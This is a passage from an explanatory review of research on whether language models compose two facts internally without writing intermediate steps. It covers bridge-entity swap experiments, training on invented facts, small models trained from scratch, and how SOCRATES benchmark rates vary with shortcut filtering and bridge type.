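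However, the blocking test was easier to pass for wrong answers. When the original answer was right, the researchers counted a change only if the model stopped giving that answer, but when it was wrong, they counted any change in the text. This could explain at least some of the difference. Blocking also doesn't show what kind of information was passing from the title to the last token, because a direct association between 'Superstition' and "Lula" would have to travel the same route.

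Yu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to model design with "back attention." According to Pan and colleagues, it lets lower layers read information from higher layers at other positions, and it substantially improved accuracy on multi-hop questions. This supports the view that the order of the layers limits models, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary model fails for that reason, because an extra connection could help in other ways.

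### Replacing one bridge with another

These experiments leave several explanations open because an answer can get better or worse for many reasons. Replacing the bridge entity is a stricter test because, if the model uses it, the answer should change to a particular new one. The clearest example is the Dallas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, in which replacing Texas with California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

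The researchers first built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They used it to graph how the features influenced one another on the Dallas question, sorted the features into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and tested the graph's predictions in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They swapped Texas for California only after these tests. A general disruption could easily stop the model from answering "Austin", but it would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted.

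Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which reduces the risk of fitting the explanation to the results. They also warn that some checks on the features are bound to succeed, because their method fixes the activity up to a chosen layer and so makes some effects before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to the model's output.

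The result of the swap also depends on how strongly the researchers insert the new features. When the new bridge was not a US state, they sometimes had to insert its features more strongly to change the answer. A strong enough insertion can show that later layers are able to turn a bridge into an answer, but not that they did so in the original question. The test would be more convincing if the researchers inserted California no more strongly than it appears in the question about Oakland.

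The answer to that question is also "Sacramento", so features taken from it may represent California but may also contain part of the answer. Taking the new bridge from a question with a different second relation avoids this problem. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with Llama 3 3B by taking a hidden state from a prompt that asked for the German translation of one word's antonym and inserting it into a prompt that asked for the Spanish translation of another word's antonym. The output should shift towards the Spanish word for the new antonym if the state contains that antonym, and towards the German word if it contains the finished answer.

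| Possible answer | Average effect of inserting the state |
|---|---|
| Spanish for the original antonym (the correct answer before the change) | −0.95 |
| German for the original antonym | −0.40 |
| Spanish for the new antonym | +0.20 |
| German for the new antonym | +0.24 |

The Spanish word for the new antonym became more likely, which is good evidence that the model used the antonym. But the original answer lost far more than the new one gained, which means much of the effect was disruption. The German word for the new antonym gained slightly more than the Spanish one, and the German word for the original antonym became less likely. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the state also contained either the German answer or a representation of translating into German. The effects were smaller for questions about the headquarters and chief executives of companies. In an arithmetic version,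 the inserted state mainly made the model give the other problem's final answer, which is not evidence that it used the intermediate number.

### A direct route alongside the bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared examples in which the logit lens ranked the intermediate item first or second in some layer with examples in which it never ranked above fifth. In the company questions, inserting a new state had a larger effect when the intermediate was visible. This fits their view that models answer some questions step by step and others directly. The result is weaker evidence for the direct route, because they chose where to insert the state using the examples with a visible intermediate. If the model kept the intermediate somewhere else in the remaining examples, inserting a state at the chosen place would have little effect in those examples too.

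They report that examples tend to fall into two groups, with 82% showing either a very strong or a very weak trace of the intermediate. The scale exaggerates this split because it uses the reciprocal of the rank, so first place scores 1, second 0.5 and tenth 0.1. "Strong" means first or second place and "weak" means eleventh or lower, leaving only eight ranks in between. The differences between tasks are more informative. The contrast between antonyms and film directors held for nearly every example, while the examples for adding 100 and doubling were more evenly spread.

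This describes different routes for different questions. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues report both within a single question. The two can coexist because several parts of a transformer contribute to the score of each possible answer. Let y(city, state) be the log-odds of "Austin" over "Sacramento" when the question names that city and the hidden states represent that state. Then

bridge effect = y(Dallas, Texas) − y(Dallas, California)
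direct effect = y(Dallas, Texas) − y(Oakland, Texas).

To measure the direct effect, a researcher would put Oakland in the question but keep the representation of Texas. Suppose the three values are 6 for Dallas with Texas, −2 for Dallas with California and 3 for Oakland with Texas. The bridge effect is 6 − (−2) = 8, and the direct effect is 6 − 3 = 3. The model answers "Sacramento" after the swap to California because −2 is below zero, even though the name Dallas still pushes the model towards "Austin". A changed answer therefore doesn't rule out a direct route. The model may also use the bridge when its answer stays the same. If the value for Dallas with California were 1, the model would still answer "Austin", although changing the state had lowered the value by 5.

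Sometimes the model appears to answer from a direct association with the subject of the question rather than through the bridge entity. Li and colleagues asked Llama 2 for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. The expected answer is England, but the model answered "Italy", even though it could recall Chinaglia's sport and where that sport comes from. The logit lens did detect association football, but less strongly than when the question named the sport. They put 12% of the 200 two-hop examples they examined in this category. In another 36%, the model gave the bridge entity as its answer, such as "France" when asked for the head of state of a person's country, so it had evidently completed the first hop but not the second.

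### Matched controls for a replacement

In the running example, the evidence would be convincing if replacing Stevie Wonder with Michael Jackson in the model's internal representation changed the answer from "Lula" to "Katherine", the name of Jackson's mother, much more often than matched replacements did. One way to make this replacement is to copy the hidden state at the end of the title from a question whose bridge entity is Michael Jackson.

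| Question that supplies the hidden state | Expected if the model uses the bridge | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "The father of the singer of 'Thriller' is" | "Katherine" | "Joseph", the name of Jackson's father, would mean that the state contained the other question's relation or answer |
| "The father of the singer of 'Sir Duke' is" | Still "Lula" | Another name would mean that copying a state disrupts the model even when the bridge stays the same |
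| "The father of a critic of 'Thriller' is" | Not "Katherine" | "Katherine" would mean that the title was enough |

The last control is needed because the copied state carries the title as well as the singer. If the model directly associates 'Thriller' with Katherine Jackson, the first replacement will succeed without the bridge entity. Changing only the part of the hidden state that represents the singer, as Lindsey and colleagues did with US states, reduces this problem. The control for this narrower change should be a change of the same size in the same layer. The researcher should choose the layer and strength on a separate set of questions, since searching for the most successful combination would favour accidental successes, as in back-patching.

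The result to report is a difference between two rates:

replacement effect = P(answer that fits the new bridge | new bridge inserted) − P(the same answer | control inserted).

Calculating this measure on the correct answers that count towards latent composability gives an idea of how many of them depended on the bridge. The calculation has to include questions where no readout detected the bridge. Experiments on selected successes, such as the Dallas example, can show that a model uses a bridge on those questions, but not how often it does so in general.

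Counting only changed answers can also miss a weaker effect. In the experiment that swapped the information stored at filler dots, for example, the other question's answer moved far up the model's ranking but seldom came first. Reporting the change in log-odds as well as the number of changed answers would capture both strong and weak effects, if the researcher also measures the log-odds change under the control replacements.

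## Checking against models whose training data are known

The search of public documents behind SOCRATES only estimates what a closed model has read. To be certain that a model never saw a pair like 'Superstition' and Lula together, a researcher needs either the model's complete training data or newly invented facts. Researchers have followed an open model through its pretraining, taught invented facts to finished models, and trained small models from scratch on invented facts alone. With more control over the data, researchers end up testing models that are less like the ones people use.

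### Following OLMo 7B through pretraining

The developers of OLMo 7B released its training sequences in training order, along with 557 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved every 1,000 training steps. Yang and colleagues indexed all the sequences and kept only two-hop questions whose head entity and answer never appeared in the same sequence. They could also see when each fact appeared in training and when the model began to answer correctly.

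In the plotted example, OLMo began to answer the one-hop questions after the relevant pairs of entities had repeatedly appeared together in its training data, and only later began to answer the two-hop question. This order is expected if the model combines the two facts, whereas a lucky guess could occur at any point in training.

OLMo answered both one-hop questions correctly at some checkpoint, without signs of guessing at any checkpoint, for only 110 two-hop questions. It answered 13 of these two-hop questions correctly at some checkpoint (11.8%), 12 of them only after learning both facts. Yang and colleagues consider the sample too small for quantitative analysis. Even if the questions were independent, a 95% Wilson interval for the 11.8% rate would run from 7% to 19%.

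Counting a correct answer at any checkpoint is a bigger problem than the sample size, because it gives the model up to 557 chances at each question. Most SOCRATES questions ask for a prize winner. Suppose a model guesses among 100 laureates and names ten different ones during pretraining. It then has a 10% chance of naming the right one at least once, close to the observed rate. Testing the shortened questions would rarely detect such a guess, because the model would have to give the same name in answer to one of them at the same checkpoint.

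The order of events is better evidence, but its strength depends on when OLMo learned the facts. If it had learned both after a tenth of pretraining, nine tenths of lucky guesses would come later, and there would be a 62% chance that at least 12 of 13 did. If it had learned them halfway through, that chance would be below 0.2%.

Other choices lower the rate. The researchers removed a question if it looked guessable at any of the 557 checkpoints, which may have removed genuine successes. They also counted a question as usable even if OLMo answered its two one-hop questions correctly at different checkpoints, so the model may never have known both facts at once. It would be fairer to measure the rate at a checkpoint chosen in advance, such as the last one. Researchers could also require the right answer at several checkpoints in a row, since a lucky guess should disappear sooner than a learned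 ability.

OLMo has the advantage of having learned natural facts from ordinary text. If even a few of the 13 successes are genuine, pretraining alone can produce latent two-hop reasoning. But we can't infer much from them about how often larger models reason this way.

### Two invented facts added by fine-tuning

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans avoided the search through training data by inventing their facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, they taught a model these facts through fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a small set of new texts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. No training text connects Russ with Showing, so the model can't have memorized the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

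The researchers created 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included both one-hop questions and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without. These examples gave the model practice in answering immediately. For the other 243 chains, it saw only the one-hop questions, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote each question in 30 ways, which makes

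450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

A low accuracy could hide a small amount of learning, so the researchers also measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. For a chance baseline, they shuffled the correct answers among the test questions and measured the loss again:

loss = −log P(answer | question)
advantage = average loss on shuffled answers − average loss on correct answers.

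Shuffling leaves every city equally frequent in the list of answers, so a model gains no advantage merely by giving common cities higher probability. It does gain one if it is even slightly more likely to connect Russ with Showing.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the one-hop facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write a chain of thought, but performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the advantage also stayed close to zero throughout training.

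Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order, with Russ's marriage in a higher layer than Hay's birthplace. But if it stored facts in random layers, about half the chains would have the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The order of the layers therefore can't fully explain a complete failure. They also trained Llama to store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones. Accuracy stayed at chance, although this training weakened the model's recall of the facts.

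In another attempt, they rewarded Llama during training for representing the bridge entity at the end of the descriptive mention. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. The experiment therefore can't establish whether a model that did represent Hay would have answered "Showing".

### When two invented facts did combine

Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly when each training document contained both facts of a chain. It also answered some correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the two facts mixed with those of ten other chains.

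Neither success quite shows the ability that the original test measured. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document mentioning both Russ and Showing lets the model associate them directly. SOCRATES excludes this subject-object shortcut. When the prompt contains the facts, the model has to combine them but doesn't have to recall either from its weights.

The researchers made the shared documents harder by putting other material between the two facts. Irrelevant details about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, though it remained above chance, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance. The loss was still lower than the baseline with ten couples, but a model that had only learned which cities shared a document with Russ would also beat a baseline drawn from all the cities. A better test would compare Showing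 with the other cities in the same document.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

The clearest success came from chains that combined one invented fact with one real fact. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers trained separately on each of 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, with no examples of two-hop questions.

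Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the real entities. It correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing the intermediate step. If it could recall the fact about the real entity in all those cases, it combined about 0.20/0.65 = 31% of the pairs in which it could recall both facts.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) reran this test with 1,380 two-hop questions. Llama answered 17% of them, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B were 11% and 66%. The effect therefore appears in a second model family, although it is smaller there.

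Balesni and colleagues are nearly right that shortcuts can't explain above-chance results in this experiment, but a person's name can still let a model guess the bridge. In one of their examples, the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Her name doesn't hint at Scala, so this weakness affects only some of the sets.

These results led the researchers to narrow their claim. The 2024 version of their paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse: LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C*, which presents the failure as general. The current version still reports that models fail to combine two invented facts learned separately, but it concludes that they can combine separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining.

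Even this narrower conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the invented fact always came first in the chain, connecting a fictional person with a real entity. The experiment did not test the reverse order, in which the model would identify Stevie Wonder from a song it knows and then recall an invented fact about him. Work on small models suggests that this order would be much harder.

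### Small models trained from scratch

Researchers can control all of a model's training data by training it from scratch on a small artificial world. The best-known early example is *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), by Boshi Wang and colleagues. In grokking, a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones. According to Balesni and colleagues, the small transformers in that study learned to combine facts through grokking, but could not do so with facts outside the trained combinations. The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts was also crucial.

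*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same kind of data to find where the ability stops. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts but used only some of them in its two-hop training questions, then tested it on new combinations. The table replaces the experiment's abstract symbols with facts about Russ and Hay.

| Facts that the model had already used in two-hop training questions | Result on the new question about Russ's spouse's birthplace |
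|---|---|
| Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace, each in other questions | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| Only Hay's birthplace | Accuracy improves, but later in training |
| Only Russ's marriage | Near chance |
| Neither | Near chance |

The model had to be trained on two-hop questions that used Hay's birthplace as the second fact, but Russ's marriage didn't have to appear in any two-hop training question. The researchers attribute this to which layers look up each fact. When the model answers "Where was Hay born?", its lower layers find the city and its upper layers only turn that result into an output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the city, which they have learned to do only for birthplaces that were the second fact in two-hop training questions.

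Several experiments support this explanation. For one-hop questions, a simple linear formula predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly from the state after layer 5, which suggests that little lookup remained. The same formula worked much less well for two-hop questions. When the researchers trained only the upper layers to apply single facts to hidden states, accuracy rose substantially in the two cases that had failed. The model generalized in all four cases when they gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, which let it use the same stored facts in both places.

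The pattern also fits the fine-tuning results. In the fully invented test, neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question, which corresponds to the last row of the table. With Scala, the invented fact came first, and pretraining may have given the model practice in looking up Scala's creator from an indirect description, which would put this case in the second row. If this explanation is right, the model should fail when a natural fact is followed by an invented one. The explanation remains a guess, because nobody knows how often pretraining text provided such practice.

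*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), by Lin, Chen and Xu, reports a simpler remedy in a similar artificial setting. They added a task in which the model receives a bridge entity and must return it. This enabled the model to combine facts it had not previously used together. They suggest that this result helps explain why pretrained models do better than models in artificial tests. Ordinary text often repeats names, so pretraining may include something like this task without anyone designing it.

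### How many examples a small model needs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training a small model needs to combine facts without writing the intermediate steps. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on profiles of invented people and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset had 20 kinds of relation and 500 people in five groups of 100, with every relation leading from one group to the next. This gives 100 × 20^k possible questions with k hops.

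| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set tested that gave over 80% accuracy | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The number of training questions rises tenfold with each additional hop, although their share of all possible questions falls. The tested training set sizes were far apart. With four hops, for example, accuracy was 6.3% after a million training questions and 100% after two million. For two hops, 20,000 was the only size tested, so the minimum may be lower.

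Yao and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Teaching easier questions first also reduced the number of examples needed for four-hop questions from two million to 100,000.

Even the two-hop result depends on extensive training on two-hop questions. Each fact that ends a chain occurs in an average of 20 possible two-hop questions, and about ten of those were in the training set. The test questions were new, but the model had almost certainly used their facts in other questions during training. This is the easiest case in the experiments of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. In the test by Balesni and colleagues that used only invented facts, the training set contained no two-hop questions about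 the tested facts.

Yao and colleagues' model did seem to use the bridge entities. When they copied in hidden states from questions with a different person at one of the hops, the correct answer became less likely. Changing the person at the first hop mattered most in the first layer, and changing later people mattered in later layers. The researchers also prove that, if attention does not depend on the head entity, some sets of relations require a number of layers L that grows with the number of hops k:

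L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits of precision, d the length of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads. The formula describes a trend and is far too weak to predict where a real model fails. For a model of this size with 16-bit precision, four hops would require at least 0.000003 layers.

An ordinary model trains on vastly more text, in which people mention the same facts in many settings and sometimes combine them, but it never receives a list of half the possible two-hop questions about those facts. Yao and colleagues found that the large data requirement persisted in pretrained versions of GPT-2 and in versions with up to 770 million weights. They did not test larger models. Their results show how a lack of practice can limit a small model, but the amount of data it needed can't simply be extrapolated to a current one.

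### Do invented facts behave like natural ones?

Yang and colleagues chose natural facts for SOCRATES to find out what ability develops during pretraining. They object that fine-tuning doesn't answer this question and can have side effects, such as making a model worse at using what it knows. Recent models also answer some two-hop questions immediately in Greenblatt's tests on natural facts, which makes it hard to treat a failure on invented facts as a general limit.

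Balesni and colleagues acknowledge the concern but argue that models represent natural and invented facts in similar ways. Their main evidence is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Other researchers have found it both in pretrained models and in models fine-tuned on invented facts. This shows that models have the same weakness with both kinds of fact, but they could still combine one kind more easily than the other.

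They suggest that the problem arises because the bridge entity has two roles. A model that learns "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce the word "Hay". To name the city where Hay was born, it needs a representation of Hay from which it can look up a birthplace, and the representation that produces the word may be unsuitable for this. Shi tested this idea by teaching models new facts about real entities, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asking for the head of state of that person's country.

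After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B could state the new facts but answered only 30% of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 54% on the same chains with its original facts. Part of this gap could come from shortcuts, since a real person and their real head of state may appear in the same documents, while a person and an invented head of state do not. But the hidden states also differed from those the second hop seemed to require. At the end of the descriptive mention, the layer 24 state was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the model learned the new fact.

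Shi then replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with the state that the original model formed when it read the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. The replacement was made in a layer where separate tests indicated that the second hop still used the bridge. On a sentence-completion version of the questions, it raised accuracy from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is strong evidence that the model could still perform the second hop and that fine-tuning had failed to give it a usable bridge.

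Shi's new training method adds a term that pulls the description's hidden state towards the state for the entity's name:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)
L_read = |h(description) − h(name)|² / |h(name)|².

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, L_keep discourages changes to other people's facts, and w sets the weight of the added terms. With this method, Qwen answered 71% of the two-hop questions. The scoring allowed the model to name the bridge before the answer, so some of these correct answers may not have been latent. When Shi rejected any reply that named the bridge or the old answer, accuracy was 50% for the new method, 35% for the original facts and at most 20% for the other training methods.

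The change also helped with the invented people in Balesni and colleagues' half-invented chains. Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. These people had no old facts to compete with the new ones, so interference from old facts can't explain the improvement.

The most direct comparison uses facts that Qwen already knew. Shi reports that Qwen combined 75% of the pairs before any further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the first fact of each pair reduced this to 57%, while the new method raised it to 89%. The facts were the same each time, so how Qwen learned them mattered. Some of the drop may have been general damage to the model, because ordinary fine-tuning in Shi's main experiment also made Qwen forget 17% of the unrelated facts it had answered correctly.

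This supports the view that failures after fine-tuning understate what pretrained models can do. Natural facts may have the same problem, though, since the new method improved results on those too. Success with invented facts is good evidence that a model can combine facts, because the usual shortcuts are missing, but the success rate depends heavily on the training method. A fairer test would spread invented facts across many ordinary documents in an open model's pretraining text, without ever mentioning the head entity and the answer together. The model would then learn invented and natural facts the same way, and researchers could compare its two-hop answers for both.

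## How the rate changes with shortcut filtering and the type of bridge

Researchers measure much less latent two-hop reasoning when they guard against shortcuts. Yang and colleagues tested models on SOCRATES and on an unfiltered set of questions with nearly the same mix of relations. They scored the unfiltered set without excluding guessable and unusable answers. Averaged over the models, latent composability was about three times as high on the unfiltered test.

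After filtering, the rate depends heavily on the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024, combined more than 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but less than 7% when it was a year.

### Two changes behind the threefold difference

Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of direct shortcuts and conclude that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is illusory. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the questions and the scoring changed at the same time and either change could have produced most of the drop.

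Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions. It guesses 12 answers correctly, combines the facts for another 5 and gets 83 wrong. Without exclusions, its rate is 17%. If the researcher excludes the 12 guesses, the rate falls to 5/88, or 5.7%, about a third as high. Twelve correct guesses in 100 is plausible because close to that share of the questions in Biran and colleagues' data is guessable, although a model may not answer all of those correctly.

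To separate the two changes, a researcher would need the rate for all four combinations of questions and scoring. The invented figures below show two ways the same threefold difference could arise.

| Questions | Scoring | Rate if the scoring matters most | Rate if the choice of questions matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | No exclusions | 15% | 15% |
| Filtered | No exclusions | 14% | 6% |
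| Unfiltered | With exclusions | 6% | 13% |
| Filtered | With exclusions | 5% | 5% |

The published comparison covers only the first and last rows. Filling in the middle rows would take little extra work, because the researcher could rescore the models' existing replies and would need new queries only for shortened versions of the unfiltered questions.

Even the part of the drop that comes from the questions may not be due entirely to shortcuts. The document search tends to remove famous people, so it may also have removed some genuine two-hop answers.

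The threefold difference is almost entirely a comparison of year questions, which dominate both sets. It can't apply to country questions, at least for the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% on them after filtering, so its unfiltered rate could be at most 1.2 times as high.

### One average for two very different rates

| Bridge entity | Share of SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
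| Country | 2.3% (166 questions) | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 96.4% (6,975 questions) | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 100% (7,232 questions) | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall rate is an average of the rates for each type, weighted by the number of questions. For GPT-4o, years and countries contribute

(6,975/7,232) × 5.7% + (166/7,232) × 84.5% = 5.5% + 1.9% = 7.4%.

This is slightly below the reported 7.6%. The calculation leaves out the 91 questions about universities and cities, and it uses the shares in the whole dataset, whereas the published rate covers only the questions whose facts GPT-4o knew. The result is still close enough to show that the overall rate is nearly the same as the rate for years. The calculation also shows that questions about countries are 2.3% of the total but about a quarter of those GPT-4o got right.

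If the two types had equal weight, GPT-4o's average would be

(84.5% + 5.7%)/2 = 45.1%,

without any change in its replies. More generally, in a test with only these two types and a share w of country questions, its rate would be 5.7% + 78.8% × w. A test with 10% country questions would give 13.6%.

The weights in SOCRATES are a by-product of how the researchers built it, but equal weights would be no less arbitrary, since nobody knows how often people ask a model questions of each type. The finding that GPT-4o combines about 8% of the facts it knows is therefore specific to this mix of questions. The average is also a poor way to track progress on questions whose bridge is a country, because a model that improved from 60% to 90% on them would gain only about 0.7 percentage points overall.

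### How much 166 questions can establish

The country rate comes from a small sample. If GPT-4o knew both facts for all 166 questions and every reply were usable, the 95% Wilson interval around 84.5% would run from 78% to 89%. With only 80 scored questions, it would run from 75% to 91%. Either way, sampling error can't explain a gap of almost 80 percentage points.

A bigger limitation is that 123 of the 166 country questions ask for a national anthem. Suppose again that GPT-4o's score covers all 166, which means it answered about 140 correctly. If it got every anthem right, it would have answered 17 of the other 43 questions correctly, or 40%. If instead it got all the other questions right, it would have answered 97 of the 123 anthem questions correctly, or 79%. The average is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can get from a university or a person to an anthem, but its rate for other facts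 about countries could be anywhere between 40% and 100%.

The intervals above are probably also too narrow, because universities in the same country share an anthem, just as people born in the same year share a prize winner.

### Leftover links and the Google Search check

The high rate for country questions could mean that some heads and answers still appear together in documents outside the six collections that Yang and colleagues searched. They therefore checked these questions with Google Search. Removing the questions whose head and answer appeared together lowered latent composability by an average of 3% in relative terms across five models. A drop of that size would take a model from 84.5% to 82.0%.

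To see how far this answers the worry, suppose that Claude 3.5 Sonnet combines facts through countries no better than through years, and that all its other correct answers come from leftover links that always work. If s is the share of country questions with such a link, then

0.826 = s + (1 − s) × 0.067, so s ≈ 0.81.

Leftover co-occurrence may add a few points to the country rate, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap. For it to explain the gap, the search of 4.8 billion documents would have had to miss a link in about 81% of the questions it passed, and Google Search would have had to miss most of those links too. If Google Search had found and removed even half of the linked questions, Claude's rate would have fallen to about 71%, a relative drop of 14%. A relative drop of 3% would mean that it found only about 15% of them.

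The check is limited because a developer may have trained a model on text that Google does not index, and because an average over five models can hide a larger drop in one of them. It also can't detect a route that needs no shared document, such as the detour through Seoul to the South Korean anthem.

### Guessing the country from a name

A name can narrow down the country without revealing it. The two older models that checked the names for SOCRATES may have missed hints that a stronger model would notice. A name doesn't narrow down the year in the same way, unless the first name was fashionable in a certain decade.

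Partial hints of this kind can't easily account for the whole gap. Suppose a name leaves four equally likely countries and the model guesses whenever it fails to combine the facts. Starting from Claude's year rate, it would reach

0.067 + 0.933 × 0.25 = 30%.

To reach 82.6%, the model's guess of the country from the university's name would have to be right about 81% of the time, and a name that revealing should have failed the check. The model would also have to know the guessed country's anthem, so even these successes would go through the bridge entity, with only the first hop guessed. How much such guesses add to the country rate is unknown. A researcher could estimate it by inventing universities with names similar to real ones and counting how often the model picks the real university's country.

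### The number of possible bridges

Countries have no advantage over years in the number of possible bridges. There are nearly 200 countries, but questions about the Nobel laureates of a person's birth year have at most about 125 possible bridges, because the prizes began in 1901. With fewer possible bridges, a model would have an easier choice and would see each bridge more often in training.

An uneven spread of questions across countries could still matter. If a few countries account for most universities in the test, a model can do well by favouring them, which the guessing check only partly detects. The number of possible bridges alone is therefore a weak explanation. The effect of the uneven spread remains a conjecture, but scoring common and rare countries separately could test it.

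### Practice with combined facts during training

Texts about universities mention facts about their countries far more often than biographies mention the prize winners of a birth year. Pretraining may therefore give a model much more practice in recalling facts about a country that the text describes only indirectly. The document search doesn't remove this practice, because it rejects only documents that contain the same head and answer. A model may still have read many texts that connect other Korean universities with the South Korean anthem.

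Experiments on small models make this explanation plausible. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a model could use a fact as the second hop only after it had used that fact as a second hop in training. Pan and colleagues report that Abramov and colleagues (2025) found that natural text often combines facts too rarely for models to begin generalizing to new combinations. If text about countries combines facts often enough and text about years does not, there would be a large gap between the two.

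For pretrained models of ordinary size, this is still a conjecture. The shared-document experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* allowed a subject-object shortcut, so it doesn't settle the question. A better test would use an open model such as OLMo. For each country, researchers could count how often its anthem appears in the training text together with some other university from that country, and check whether the model does better where the count is high. They would have to compare countries that are about equally famous, because fame both raises the count and makes the single facts easier to recall.

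### Recalling a number and using it

In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes extracted countries more often than years, so a model may represent countries more distinctly. This comparison is only a correlation, and practice during training could produce both the clearer representation and the higher success rate for countries.

Greenblatt's tests on number questions, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, suggest that models have more difficulty using a number than finding it. He asked models for the sum of two facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Claude Opus 4.5 immediately gave the right number for 85.7% of the questions when the prompt repeated each question five times. When he asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, tested with filler tokens, fell from 89.0%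 to 36.0%.

Opus 4.5 could almost certainly recall the elements, since it answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions in Greenblatt's main test correctly. If it could use a sum as easily as write one, it should have named the element in roughly 85% of cases. One possible reason it fell short is that the sum becomes available only in the last layers, where the model can still output it but too few layers remain for another lookup. This explanation may apply less strongly to SOCRATES, because addition takes longer than recalling a birth year.

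A number can serve as a bridge when the prompt contains the facts. In another experiment, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, such as a list of years with each year's Nobel laureate in physics. With repeats, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. He points out that the model could do this by matching strings, without recalling anything. Numbers therefore seem to cause difficulty when the model has to use one to retrieve a fact from its weights.

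*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-hop questions about birth years, with the facts supplied in the prompt. It trained models with up to 8 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens, then gave them seven short sentences. Three stated someone's birth year, three said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asked for a birth year. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The largest transformers scored about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of that advantage over guessing.

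In these questions, however, the year is the answer and the bridge is a person. The prompt also contains all the facts, so the model has nothing to recall. Results were no better on versions about subjects other than birth years, which suggests that smaller models have difficulty with two hops in general rather than with years.

### Prize winners as a harder second hop

The country and year questions differ in their second relation as well as in their bridge. Most country questions ask for an anthem, while 5,118 of the 6,975 year questions ask for a prize winner. A model may answer correctly when asked directly who won a prize, but recall the winner too weakly to complete a two-step question. This would partly explain the low rate for year questions.

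Greenblatt found that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of facts, even when the bridge is always a number. His usual questions include many about award winners. When he kept only questions about which US state was the nth to join the union and which element has a given atomic number, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, with filler tokens in both cases. He chose these facts because he thought they were better known.

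Gemini 3 Pro instead fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini is much better at recalling award winners. He also notes that the examples in the prompt changed along with the questions and that Gemini's behaviour in these tests was somewhat unreliable. His results can't be compared directly with SOCRATES because the questions and scoring differ. Still, a 21-point change within one type of bridge makes it hard to treat 6% as the general rate when the bridge is a year.

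SOCRATES already allows a better test, because its other 1,857 year questions ask for something besides a prize winner, such as the city that hosted an event. If models do much better on these questions, the second relation explains part of the gap. If they do equally badly, the year itself is the more likely cause.

### Tests in other languages

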